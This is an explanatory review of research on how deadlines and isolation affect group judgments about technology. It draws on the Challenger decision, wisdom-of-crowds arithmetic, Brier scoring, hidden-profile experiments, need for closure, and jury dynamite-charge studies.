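# Time pressure and information isolation in high-stakes group judgments about technology

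## Deadlines, isolation and how group judgments are scored

A group judgment is one answer, forecast or decision that a group gives as its own. Launch teams, intelligence panels, juries and company boards all make them, and when the subject is a technology they often have to work fast and with little outside contact. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. The company's managers reversed that advice after a private discussion of about thirty minutes. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later found that the officials who decided to launch had not known that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it.

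A company deciding overnight whether to shut down an AI model faces the same two conditions, little time and few people involved. Researchers have studied both, mostly separately and mostly on subjects other than technology. They have also used the same terms to mean different things, so the definitions need some care.

### Real and felt time pressure

Time pressure is having, or feeling that one has, less time than a task needs. People can be short of time without feeling it, or feel short of time when they are not. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello describe a time constraint as a deadline, whether self-imposed or set by others. Ordóñez and Benson speak of time pressure only when the deadline causes stress. A group that needs a day and has a week is under a time constraint but not time pressure. Researchers still disagree about how a shortage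 of time produces the feeling of pressure, and the chapter compares a ratio model, a difference model and a relative difference model. The choice of model matters when, for example, one group has 10 minutes for a 20-minute job and another has 120 minutes for a 130-minute job. Both are ten minutes short, but only the first has half the time it needs.

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) builds on the distinction between deadline and stress. Its 109 participants, 85 of them final-year medical students and the rest doctors and nurses, answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge. They then answered the same questions using a medical search engine, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes for each search. After each question they rated how adequate the time had been. They got 41.0% right when they rated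 the time as too short and 64.7% when they rated it as more than enough. For the same questions before the search, the gap was much smaller, 30.7% against 36.1%, so most of it arose during the timed part. But this comparison uses the participants' ratings, not the time limits, which the researchers assigned at random. A question that someone found hard to look up could have caused both the wrong answer and the feeling of being rushed.

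Testing the effect of perceived time pressure alone requires giving everyone the same time limit. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) gave 163 students a game in which players draw 100 cards from four decks and have to learn which two decks pay off in the long run. The researchers told both groups to pick each card within two seconds. In a single remark at the start, they told one group that this was usually enough time to learn the game, and the other that it usually was not. Students in the "enough" group drew on average 22.49 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, compared with 9.14 more in the other group, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation.

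Mann and Tan (1993) had predicted this kind of result in *The Hassled Decision Maker*, suggesting that people who feel pressed may decide worse even when they have enough time. In *Do I have enough time?*, however, participants were told that ten minutes was either enough or too little for 30 word-association problems, and this made no difference to their scores or to the time they spent on each item. The size of the effect is still quite uncertain, because the two experiments were small, used different tasks and had opposite results.

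A deadline can also help. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews laboratory work in which people under pressure adapt by filtering (attending to the important information and dropping the rest) or by acceleration (doing the same thinking faster). Some of those studies found that pressure made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded, or helped them stop procrastinating. When Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced managers about a recent hurried decision, some saw the pressure as a hindrance and others as a useful challenge. All of this evidence concerns individuals, and in much of the laboratory work, students chose between hypothetical apartments or gambles.

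### Two kinds of isolation

Isolation within the group means members form their judgments without hearing one another. Isolation from outside means the whole group has no access to outside information, critics or colleagues. Either can occur without the other. Sequestered jurors, who are kept together and away from the public, the press and family, may talk to one another for days and to nobody else. Forecasters who work alone at home with full internet access are isolated from one another but not from outside information.

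The case for isolation within the group is mostly arithmetic. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, explain that averaging many estimates works when the individual errors are large but unbiased, because they then cancel out. An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem makes this exact:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

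Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each member's estimate and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 100 and two members guess 80 and 130. Their average individual error is (400 + 900)/2 = 650, their diversity is 625, and their average of 105 has a collective error of 25. If they guess 120 and 130 instead, their average individual error is still 650, but their diversity falls to 25 and their collective error rises to 625. Their errors are now correlated, which means the members share mistakes that averaging their judgments does not remove.

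Members who hear one another before judging tend to converge, which lowers diversity, but they may also learn something that lowers individual error. Discussion helps only if individual error falls more than diversity does, and the theorem can't be used to predict whether it will.

Isolation from outside works differently because it keeps out both harmful and helpful influences. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, lists pretrial publicity and inadmissible evidence among the things that consistently affect verdicts, though jurors are legally supposed to disregard both. But isolation also keeps out corrections, such as a fact that nobody in the room has or a colleague who would have spotted the mistake. According to Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), the psychologist Irving Janis counted a group's insulation among the causes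 of groupthink, his name for a close group's tendency to seek agreement at the expense of weighing the alternatives. Janis also described "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to keep adverse information from the rest. Aldag thinks the evidence for Janis's theory as a whole is poor, but even if the theory is wrong, a closed group cannot use a fact it never receives.

Confusing the two kinds of isolation leads to bad remedies. Isolating a group from outsiders does not make its members independent of one another. It may make them less independent, since people who have all read only the same briefing will have the same gaps in their knowledge, even if they never talk to each other.

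### Accuracy, agreement, confidence and speed

Accuracy is how close a judgment comes to the truth. Agreement is how close the members' judgments are to one another, confidence is how sure the members say they are, and speed is how soon they answer. Agreement, confidence and speed are easy to measure when the group makes its judgment, so they are tempting substitutes for accuracy.

Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, each student in a separate cubicle, and asked factual questions such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Students gave five estimates in a row for each question and earned money for estimates near the truth, with no reward for matching anyone else. On some questions they saw the others' estimates, or the average, between rounds, and on others they saw neither. When students saw what others had said, their estimates converged and their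 confidence rose, which would have looked like progress to an onlooker, but the group's collective error fell only slightly.

Confidence can be some guide to accuracy. In the medical study by van der Vegt and colleagues, people who felt rushed were both less accurate and less confident. But they worked alone, whereas the students in Zurich had other people's answers to reassure them.

Speed is a difficult measure of group judgment because a quick answer may only mean that the question was easy, and because delay in an emergency does damage. A group that takes a day longer to reach a slightly better plan for a chemical leak has not clearly done better.

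### Calibration and the Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for probability judgments is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

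Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs (Brier 1950, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). The squared gap between forecast and outcome has this property. A forecaster who believes rain is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25. Brier's formula adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which version each paper used.

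Calibration is narrower than accuracy. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a group calls 75% likely, about three in four should occur. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, shows how the two relate:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better, and it is zero when calibration is perfect. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs overall, and it is highest when the event happens half the time. Kolassa works through an example with 64 forecasts. The forecaster said 75% twelve times and the event happened nine times, so those forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The forecaster also said 0% eight times, which was too low because the event happened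 in two of those cases. With reliability at 0.012, resolution at 0.061 and uncertainty at 0.249, the overall score is about 0.199.

The split matters because a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. In Kolassa's example, the event happened 30 times out of 64. Someone who forecast 47% every time would have had almost perfect calibration and a score of about 0.249.

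Neither measure is very informative about a single judgment. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of 0.8 will get a bad-looking score of 0.64 one time in five. Assessing a group requires many judgments with known outcomes, and the available kinds of evidence differ most in whether they can provide them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence that a condition changes accuracy, because the researchers usually know the right answer beforehand and can assign people at random to a deadline or to a cubicle. But experiments are less realistic, since the stakes are small, the participants are strangers to each other, and the studies above used trivia and card games.

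Forecasting tournaments ask people for probabilities on real events and score them once the outcomes are known. Organisers can measure calibration over hundreds of questions, but they must choose questions that somebody can settle clearly and fairly soon. Warnings are also hard to score, because if officials heed a forecast that a rocket will fail and call off the launch, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

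Juries make high-stakes decisions in isolation, but we rarely learn whether the defendant was guilty. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) partly gets around this by using the trial judge as a second opinion. In 290 American criminal trials, judge and jury agreed on the verdict 77% of the time, compared with the 62% expected by chance. If judge and jury are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.77 gives p = 0.87.

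The same equation has a second solution, p = 0.13, because judge and jury agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. Spencer takes the higher figure and treats it as an upper limit. Judge and jury hear the same evidence and live in the same community, so they probably share some errors, and shared errors inflate agreement. The 290 trials came from four places that researchers picked for convenience, so even the upper limit applies only to those cases.

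Researchers can also stage mock trials, and 136 of the 206 studies that Devine and colleagues reviewed did so. Mock trials give researchers control and let them listen to deliberations, which they can rarely do with real juries. However, there is no known correct verdict unless researchers build one into the case, and a typical mock jury gets 30 minutes to deliberate. Interviews with former jurors depend on memory. Court records cover many real verdicts, but include only the variables that clerks recorded.

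Case studies of crises are the richest evidence but the weakest for this purpose. They can show how a warning got lost on a particular night, but not how often that happens, because their writers knew how each story ended and picked it for its ending. Aldag notes that Janis built the theory of groupthink on famous fiascoes such as the failure to prepare for Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs landing, and attributes the theory's survival partly to "retrospective sensemaking". Janis also included some successes, but he picked them because they were successes, so they have the same defect. We lack a count of the closed, hurried groups that decided well and that nobody wrote about. One official inquiry may also determine how everyone later reads a case, as *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, observes of the Challenger commission.

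### What is special about technology

Judgments about technology are harder to score than most because there are few similar past cases. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, and has thousands of earlier days to compare. Thiokol's engineers had no flight colder than 53°F to compare, and a group deciding about a new kind of weapon or AI system may have nothing comparable at all. Without similar cases, the group has no base rate to start from, and no one can check its calibration on that kind of judgment.

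The relevant knowledge also tends to be limited to a few specialists, so a good answer may depend on one person speaking up and the others understanding them. Strictly isolating group members from one another is therefore riskier than it is when they guess a population figure, which everyone knows a little about. Isolating the group from outsiders is also riskier, since the person with the relevant knowledge may not be in the group.

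The people who know the most about a technology often want a particular answer. The firm that built a device wants to sell it, the agency that ordered it wants to use it, and a rival or a campaigner may want it stopped. These interests push errors in one direction, so ten engineers from the same company can make their estimates in isolation and still all be biased the same way. Averaging their estimates will not remove that bias.

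## How a deadline changes what a group discusses

When specialists each know something different about a technology, the group can use a fact only after somebody mentions it. Mentioning facts takes time, so a deadline can make a group's judgment worse even if every member thinks as clearly as usual. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can find the best answer only by pooling their unshared information, meaning facts that only one of them knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that discussion tended to preserve any bias the uneven spread of facts had created.

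### Dealing out a hidden profile

In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, Bowman (2002) asked 354 students at Michigan State University to play managers at a drug company. Groups of three had to choose which of two invented cholesterol drugs to market. Taken together, the facts favoured Drug B, which had 12 good facts, 7 neutral and 9 bad, while Drug A had 9 good, 7 neutral and 12 bad. But no student saw all 56 facts. Each member of a group got the same 26, plus ten that the other two did not have.

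| | Drug A: good / neutral / bad | Drug B: good / neutral / bad |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts together | 9 / 7 / 12 | 12 / 7 / 9 |
| Shared by all three members | 6 / 7 / 0 | 0 / 7 / 6 |
| Held by each member alone | 1 / 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| What each member reads | 7 / 7 / 4 | 4 / 7 / 7 |

All three members knew six advantages of Drug A and six drawbacks of Drug B. Each drawback of A and each advantage of B appeared on only one member's sheet. The student who knew that Drug B had cut cholesterol by 33% in a three-month trial, with no toxic side effects, also knew that two of 11 beagles had developed liver disease on Drug A. A different student knew that two in a hundred patients on Drug A had developed cataracts. Each student saw more advantages and fewer drawbacks for A than for B, and before the discussion 87% of them preferred A. Separately, 49 students read all the facts and 82% preferred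 B, so B counts as the right answer, though nearly a fifth of these fully informed readers disagreed.

Suppose that every fact counts equally and that members mention their good and bad facts in proportion to how many they hold. Each member then has to hear more than half of the other two members' 20 unshared facts before the tally favours B. For all three to reach that point, the group has to mention more than 15 of its 30 unshared facts.

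Shared facts are also more likely to come up, because three people can mention them. If each member mentions any given fact on their sheet with probability p, the group hears an unshared fact with probability p and a shared fact with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. In a long discussion where p is 0.5, the group hears 88% of the shared facts and 50% of the unshared ones. In a short discussion where p is 0.1, it hears 27% and 10%. A shared fact is therefore less than twice as likely to come up as an unshared one in the long discussion, but nearly three times as likely in the short one, even if no one feels stressed. This is a simplified form of Stasser and Titus's information-sampling model, and real members do not pick facts at random. They also repeat shared facts more often, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (2018) attributes some of the trouble to listeners who fail to discount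 what they have already heard.

### Hurried and unhurried groups

Bowman ran 118 groups, 60 hurried and 58 unhurried, and set no deadline for any of them. Bowman gave the hurried groups a stopwatch and told them that the fastest groups to choose correctly would enter a lottery for $60. Any unhurried group that chose correctly entered the lottery, and Bowman told these groups that there was no need to rush.

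The groups also differed in what they could consult. Some handed back their fact sheets and talked from memory, some kept their sheets, and some kept sheets on which Bowman had underlined the facts that only that member had. Members could tell the others anything on their sheets but could not show them the sheets.

| Access to the facts | Hurried groups choosing B | Unhurried groups choosing B |
|---|---|---|
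| From memory | 18.8% (3 of 16) | 20.0% (3 of 15) |
| With their sheets | 23.3% (7 of 30) | 44.8% (13 of 29) |
| With unshared facts underlined | 42.9% (6 of 14) | 71.4% (10 of 14) |

Across all three kinds of access, 27% of hurried groups and 45% of unhurried groups chose the better drug, a statistically reliable difference. Groups with underlined facts did reliably better than groups with plain sheets or no sheets, but plain sheets did not reliably improve on memory. Bowman found no reliable interaction between time pressure and access, so the harm from hurrying did not clearly depend on what members had in front of them. Within each row of the table, the gap between hurried and unhurried groups could be chance, although the gap in the middle row came close to the usual threshold for significance. With 14 groups in a cell, one group choosing differently would change the cell's percentage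 by about seven points.

*Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (Bowman and Wittenbaum, 2012), the published version, makes a slightly stronger claim than the thesis. According to its summary, unhurried groups did better "particularly when groups had access to information". The percentages fit that pattern, but the thesis's own test did not support it.

If the pattern is real, a likely explanation is that people who have forgotten the facts gain little from extra time to discuss them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) also discuss the limits of members' memory in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, a study in which most groups picked the worse option even though they were paid.

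The hurried discussions lasted 218 seconds on average, and the unhurried ones 715. To air 16 unshared facts in 218 seconds, a group would have to produce one every 14 seconds and do nothing else. On a questionnaire, the hurried groups reported dwelling more on facts that everyone already knew (3.69 against 2.79 on a nine-point scale), though people may misremember what they talked about. The published paper also reports on the discussions themselves, in which groups talking from memory favoured shared facts, while groups with their sheets favoured unshared ones, more strongly when they were not rushed.

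In Bowman's experiment, even a hurried discussion was better than none. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, measure a group's potential by averaging how well its members decide before they talk. Here that potential was 13%, the share of students who preferred B at the start, and the hurried groups did about twice as well.

Bowman had expected pressure to help, so wishful reading of the data probably doesn't explain the harm. A bigger reservation is that the hurried groups were not very distressed. They rated their anxiety and stress at 3.05 out of nine, against 2.33 for the unhurried groups. Their errors probably came more from short discussions than from fear, and they may have accepted some risk of error for a chance at the prize. Frightened people facing a fixed deadline could do worse or concentrate better, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

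### The attentional focus model

Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed the best-known theory of time pressure in groups, the attentional focus model, in 1992. In this model, pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever stands out most in the task and the conversation. This helps if the group needs those things and hurts if it needs something less obvious. Karau and Kelly reviewed the evidence for the model in a 2004 chapter, *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, and called that body of research small but growing.

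The model also covers groups with too much time, whose members drift into socialising and off-topic talk. A moderate limit brings them back to the task, but a severe one makes them ignore anything whose relevance is not immediately clear. Performance should therefore rise with time pressure up to a point and then fall, following the inverted U that psychologists had long proposed for arousal in general.

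Part of the theory has reasonable support. Bowman's thesis cites experiments by Karau and Kelly in which groups short of time worked faster and paid more attention to the task, but produced less creative work. It is harder to predict what a group will find salient, and the theory has not done this well for hidden profiles.

Kelly and Karau (1999), in *Group decision making*, gave groups a similar choice between two cholesterol drugs and varied how misleading each member's facts were. When the facts already favoured the right drug, time pressure improved the groups' choices. When they mildly favoured the wrong drug, pressure made the choices worse. Both results fit the model, since the facts everyone shared would stand out and pressure would make the group rely on them. When the facts strongly favoured the wrong drug, the hurried groups did somewhat better, contrary to the model, though the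 difference only approached statistical significance.

Kelly and Karau's result suggested that unshared facts might be the salient ones in a strongly misleading task, because they contradict what everyone believes. Bowman therefore predicted that time pressure would help groups, but found that it hurt them, and then concluded that the shared facts must have been the salient ones. Because the model can explain either result once it is known, it has not predicted anything, and Bowman concedes that it cannot precisely identify which features of a task a group will notice.

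The groups with underlined facts offer a fairer test, because the experimenter made their unshared facts stand out. If pressure draws attention to whatever is salient, the hurried groups should have done at least as well as the unhurried ones. But only 6 of the 14 hurried groups chose correctly, compared with 10 of the 14 unhurried groups. With so few groups, this is weak evidence against the model. Members with underlined sheets also reported more stress, perhaps because they had received a new sheet just before the discussion.

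### Why the experiments disagree

A third experiment, in Karau's 1993 doctoral thesis *Group interaction and group decision-making*, also had groups of three choose between two drugs, with their fact sheets available throughout. Karau found that time pressure led to worse decisions when each member's facts strongly favoured the wrong drug, but not when they favoured it mildly. Six years later, Kelly and Karau found the reverse.

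| Experiment | Facts during discussion | Mildly misleading facts | Strongly misleading facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karau | On sheets | No harm from pressure | Harm |
| Kelly and Karau | From memory | Harm | Hint of benefit |
| Bowman | From memory | Not tested | No difference |
| Bowman | On sheets | Not tested | Worse, but not reliably so |

Some of the conflict disappears when groups that worked from memory are separated from groups that could consult information sheets. When the facts were strongly misleading and groups had sheets, hurried groups did worse in both experiments that tested this, although Bowman's difference for those groups alone was not reliable. When the facts were strongly misleading and groups had no sheets, Bowman found no effect of time pressure, and the benefit in Kelly and Karau's experiment was small enough to be chance. The results still conflict for mildly misleading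 facts. Reliance on memory may again explain the difference, but none of the three experiments compared memory with sheets in that condition.

Bowman blames the way Kelly and Karau created the pressure. Their hurried groups had to imagine that the company's president had called a surprise meeting and demanded a decision, while their unhurried groups could take as long as they needed. Bowman argues that this produced little pressure. All the groups felt fairly relaxed, the two sets did not differ in stress, and the hurried discussions were only marginally shorter. Bowman adds that the setup may have made the hurried groups feel more accountable, because they expected to report to the president. It also emphasized the need for a correct decision more to the hurried groups, which may have convinced them that a correct answer existed.

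The point about pressure is the best supported. In Bowman's experiment the pressure accounted for about a third of the variation in discussion length, a much bigger effect than the marginal one in the earlier study. (The script in the appendix to Bowman's thesis still contains the story of the president's meeting, where the main text describes the lottery. The large differences in pace suggest that the groups did get the lottery version.)

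Accountability is a weaker explanation. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!*, list accountability to an outside audience among the measures that have improved neither the exchange of information nor the decisions in hidden-profile tasks. Bowman found that hurried and unhurried groups felt equally accountable under the new instructions, but this does not show that the old instructions had made them feel differently accountable.

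There is more evidence for the effect of believing that a correct answer exists. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave groups of students a murder mystery and led some groups to think they had enough evidence to solve it and others to think they did not. Groups that thought the case was solvable were better at finding the hidden answer. If the president's meeting had a similar effect, it could have cancelled the harm from haste. The finding matters outside the laboratory because people who must decide quickly whether a rocket or a reactor is safe often cannot be sure that their evidence is enough.

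### Whether more time helps

The evidence that unshared facts matter is much stronger than the evidence that more time helps groups share them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. As Nicholson and colleagues report, the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much of the unshared information the group mentioned, which is large for this kind of research. Its correlation with the share of discussion spent on unshared facts was only 0.25. Mentioning each fact seems to matter more than discussing it at length. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, cite another result of the same analysis: groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

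A group that talks for longer has more time to share its facts, but it may not share them. Sharika and colleagues gave groups of three to six people up to 15 minutes to pick the best of three candidates for a university post. Of the 44 groups they analysed, 23 chose correctly. Those groups talked for a median of 9.3 minutes and the others for 8.2, a difference too small and uncertain to show whether talking longer helped. The groups decided when to stop, so a short discussion could mean that a group had given up early or that it had solved the problem quickly.

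In Bowman's data, by contrast, groups that talked longer were more often right, with a correlation of 0.37. Some of that correlation must come from the experiment's design, which made some groups hurry.

Members can also hear every fact and still get the answer wrong. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people only the facts that one group member would have, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. The readers hardly ever found the right answer. People who have formed a preference tend to judge new facts by how well they fit it. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if members shared all their information.

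How a group uses its first few minutes may therefore matter more than how much time it has in total. In another experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, described by Nicholson and colleagues, 40% of groups that exchanged facts before sharing their preferences solved the problem, compared with 7% of groups that shared their preferences first. This suggests that opening with a quick show of hands to save time can make a group less likely to find the right answer.

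Some studies find no benefit from longer discussion. Kerr (1981), in *Social transition schemes*, modelled how groups move towards agreement, using the probability that a group with one split of votes will shift to another. According to Bowman's review, Kerr's mock juries followed much the same path whatever their time limit. Mock trials seldom have a known correct verdict, so this leaves open whether the limits changed how often jurors were right. The review also cites a study in which groups that sat in meetings talked longer than groups that stood but made no better decisions. In another, groups told to value accuracy also talked longer without benefit.

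These results are easier to reconcile with Bowman's if extra time helps most at the start and less and less afterwards. Moore and Tenney (2012) conclude in their research review, *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, that time pressure generally lowers the quality of a group's work, because people explore less and fall back on familiar methods. But they distinguish performance, the quality of the result, from productivity, which also counts the time spent. Each extra minute improves the result less than the one before, so a well-chosen deadline can raise productivity even though it lowers performance.

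Going by Bowman's averages, the hurried groups made about four correct and 12 wrong choices per hour of discussion, while the unhurried groups made about two correct and three wrong. Hurrying might suit a firm that makes hundreds of small, reversible decisions, but a launch team makes one decision, and the time it saves cannot make up for a disaster.

In working teams, the effect of pressure seems to depend on who manages the time. Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015), in *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, asked 111 project teams how much time pressure they felt. Where leaders actively scheduled, coordinated and paced the work, pressure was mostly associated with better performance, because teams planned and monitored their work more. Where leaders did little of this, a small amount of pressure was associated with better performance, and moderate or high pressure with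 worse. The teams were doing long projects and the researchers did not assign the pressure, so the finding is weak evidence about a single urgent decision. It does suggest that studies disagree partly because the same deadline can prompt one team to organise itself and another to drop its planning.

Time pressure can also undo the advantage of having varied members. In an experiment with 142 four-person teams, Kearney (2022, *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure*) found that perceived time pressure hurt mixed-gender teams more than single-gender teams. As the pressure rose, members of more diverse teams withdrew, and their teams then gained less from exchanging and working through information. A group that recruits people for their different knowledge may likewise lose the benefit of that knowledge when time runs short.

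None of these experiments separates the time a group needs to state its facts from the time it needs to weigh them, but a newer design could. *Group identification drives brain integration for collective performance* (2025) used a murder mystery with 24 clues, in which each member held 18 common clues and two private ones. The common clues pointed to the wrong suspects. The procedure has separate stages for reading, sharing private information, discussing and deciding. Shortening one stage at a time would show whether time pressure harms decisions by keeping facts out of the discussion or by leaving members too little time to change their minds.

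Bowman's unhurried groups reported more difficulty reaching agreement than the hurried ones, and so did the groups with underlined facts. These groups chose best, but they had more conflicting facts to deal with. Talking less would have made it easier to satisfy the wish to have the matter settled, which psychologists call need for closure.

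## How a deadline presses dissenters to agree

People who want a matter settled tend to resent anyone who keeps it open. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) sets out the theory of this need for closure, which any definite answer will satisfy, right or wrong. Some people have a stronger need for closure than others. Time pressure, fatigue and background noise can also raise it, as they all make careful thought harder.

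In the theory, people with a high need for closure want an answer as soon as possible, so they "seize" on a plausible answer that comes to mind early. They also want to keep that answer for as long as possible, so they "freeze" on it and resist anything that would reopen the question. A deadline therefore shortens a discussion and can also make people less willing to use the time they have left.

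Kruglanski and Freund demonstrated this seizing in a 1983 study of trainee teachers in Israel. The teachers all marked the same school composition, but some saw an Ashkenazi surname on it and others a Sephardi one. Israeli stereotypes credited Ashkenazi Jews with more academic ability, and hurried teachers gave the composition 17 fewer points out of 100 when it had the Sephardi surname. The gap disappeared among teachers who had plenty of time and expected others to evaluate their marking, but because both conditions changed at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

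Negotiators often begin by assuming, wrongly, that whatever one side gains the other must lose. In two studies reported in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003), those under time pressure were less likely to give up this assumption as they talked, and they reached agreements that served both sides less well. The researchers attributed the effect to a higher need for closure.

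### Rejection near the deadline

A group member who wants closure usually needs the others to agree, so a dissenter is an obstacle. Kruglanski and Webster tested this in 1991 with groups of Israeli scouts who were choosing a campsite. Someone secretly working with the experimenters argued against the others' choice either early in the discussion or close to the deadline. The scouts rejected this person more strongly when the disagreement came close to the deadline.

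Groups may reject dissenters more near a deadline because they need closure. They may also do so because a late objection disrupts their plans more than an early one, and people may reasonably wonder why the objector waited. Kruglanski and Webster also found more rejection of dissenters when they exposed groups to unpleasant noise. Noise does not shorten the discussion or delay objections, so this result favours need for closure as the explanation.

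In *Motivated cognition and group interaction*, De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999) studied the same need in committees. Students in groups of four played department managers dividing a cash prize among deserving employees, and the researchers videotaped the discussions and coded everything the students said. In one study, 24 committees at the University of Rome talked for half an hour before the researchers put half of them under time pressure. The hurried committees went on for another 20 minutes on average, and the others for another 36. Hurried members kept more strictly to the task and spent less of the discussion on friendly remarks.

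Their other study compared committees whose members all had a high need for closure by temperament with committees whose members all had a low one. Members of the high-need committees pressed one another harder to conform, and a few people did more of the talking. The study did not vary deadlines, so the evidence that deadlines cause conformity pressure in committees is indirect. Time pressure raises need for closure, and groups with a high need for closure press harder for agreement. *Effects of need for closure on creativity in small group interactions* has the same gap. Time pressure reduced the share of creative contributions in its first experiment, but the link to conformity pressure comes from its third, which again sorted people by temperament.

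Kruglanski and colleagues later called this pattern "group-centrism" in *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006). It includes pressure towards uniform opinions, rejection of dissenters, resistance to change and a liking for autocratic leaders. Unlike Janis's groupthink, it does not require a close-knit group, only members who badly want an answer.

Wanting agreement does not make everyone give way, though. In 1993 Kruglanski, Webster and Klem told people they were on a two-person jury and exposed some of them to noise, which made them keener to agree with their partner. In noisy conditions, participants who had formed a firm opinion from reading a legal analysis refused to change their minds, while those who had not read one became easier to persuade. If a deadline works like noise, a split group that is running out of time will tend to move towards its most confident members, whether or not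 they are right.

### The dynamite charge

American judges sometimes give a deadlocked jury an extra instruction urging it to agree. It is known as the dynamite charge, or the Allen charge, after the 1896 case in which the US Supreme Court approved it. The wording goes back to an 1851 Massachusetts case. The judge in Allen's trial told jurors in the minority to ask whether a doubt was reasonable if it made no impression on so many equally honest and intelligent people. He also told jurors to listen "with a disposition to be convinced".

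Thimsen, Bornstein and Miller (2009) argue in *The Dynamite Charge* that jurors may infer a time limit from the charge, although it sets none. Their paper opens with the trial of John White, who shot a teenage boy in New York. In December 2007, after four days of deliberation, the jury reported that it could not agree. The judge replied that the jurors might have to return the next day, a Sunday, two days before Christmas. Forty-five minutes later, the jury found White guilty of manslaughter. One of the two jurors who had resisted that verdict later called the process "a joke".

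Appeal courts treat a quick verdict after the charge as a sign of coercion. They let a verdict stand when the jury had deliberated for four and a half hours after the charge, but objected when a jury that had been deadlocked for ten hours took an hour and a half. But Thimsen and colleagues concede that a quick verdict can also mean the jury had nearly agreed already.

In *Dynamite Charge*, Kassin, Smith and Tulloch (1990) led 72 mock jurors to believe that they were deliberating by casting votes and passing notes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the majority or the minority of a three-to-one split. After the third round of voting, half the participants received the dynamite charge and the other half did not.

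Minority jurors who received the dynamite charge, a judge's instruction urging a deadlocked jury to reach a verdict, felt coerced and changed their votes more often, while those who did not receive it held firm. Majority jurors who received it increasingly pressured the minority. According to Thimsen and colleagues, the minority also perceived pressure that nobody was applying. Of those who heard the charge, 91% thought the judge required a verdict, compared with 55% of the others. Both figures are too high, because a jury is entitled to disagree.

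Passing notes is a poor imitation of jury deliberation, so the same team went on to study juries that talked. In *Effects of the Dynamite Charge on the Deliberations of Deadlocked Mock Juries*, Smith and Kassin (1993) had students read the transcript of an assault trial and say how they would vote. The researchers then formed six-person juries, each split four to two for conviction or for acquittal. Of the 1,011 students who took part, 378 made up the 63 deadlocked juries in the analysis.

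The charge again made minority jurors feel coerced and change their votes. Majority jurors felt less pressure after hearing it, which fits the earlier result, because when a judge tells the minority to reconsider, the majority doesn't have to. The charge also sped up deliberation, but only in juries that leaned towards conviction.

Both experiments used students or other volunteers, and nobody's freedom was at stake. They are good evidence that the charge moves votes from the minority to the majority, but they cannot show whether it makes verdicts less accurate, because neither trial had a known correct verdict.

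Thimsen and colleagues criticize the charge for how it affects jury deliberation. They distinguish informational influence, in which other people's arguments change someone's mind, from normative influence, in which someone agrees in public but not in private. The Supreme Court wanted jurors to persuade one another, but the experiments suggest that the charge mostly produces outward agreement. The rest of their argument draws on general research about stress and time pressure, which is less direct evidence about juries.

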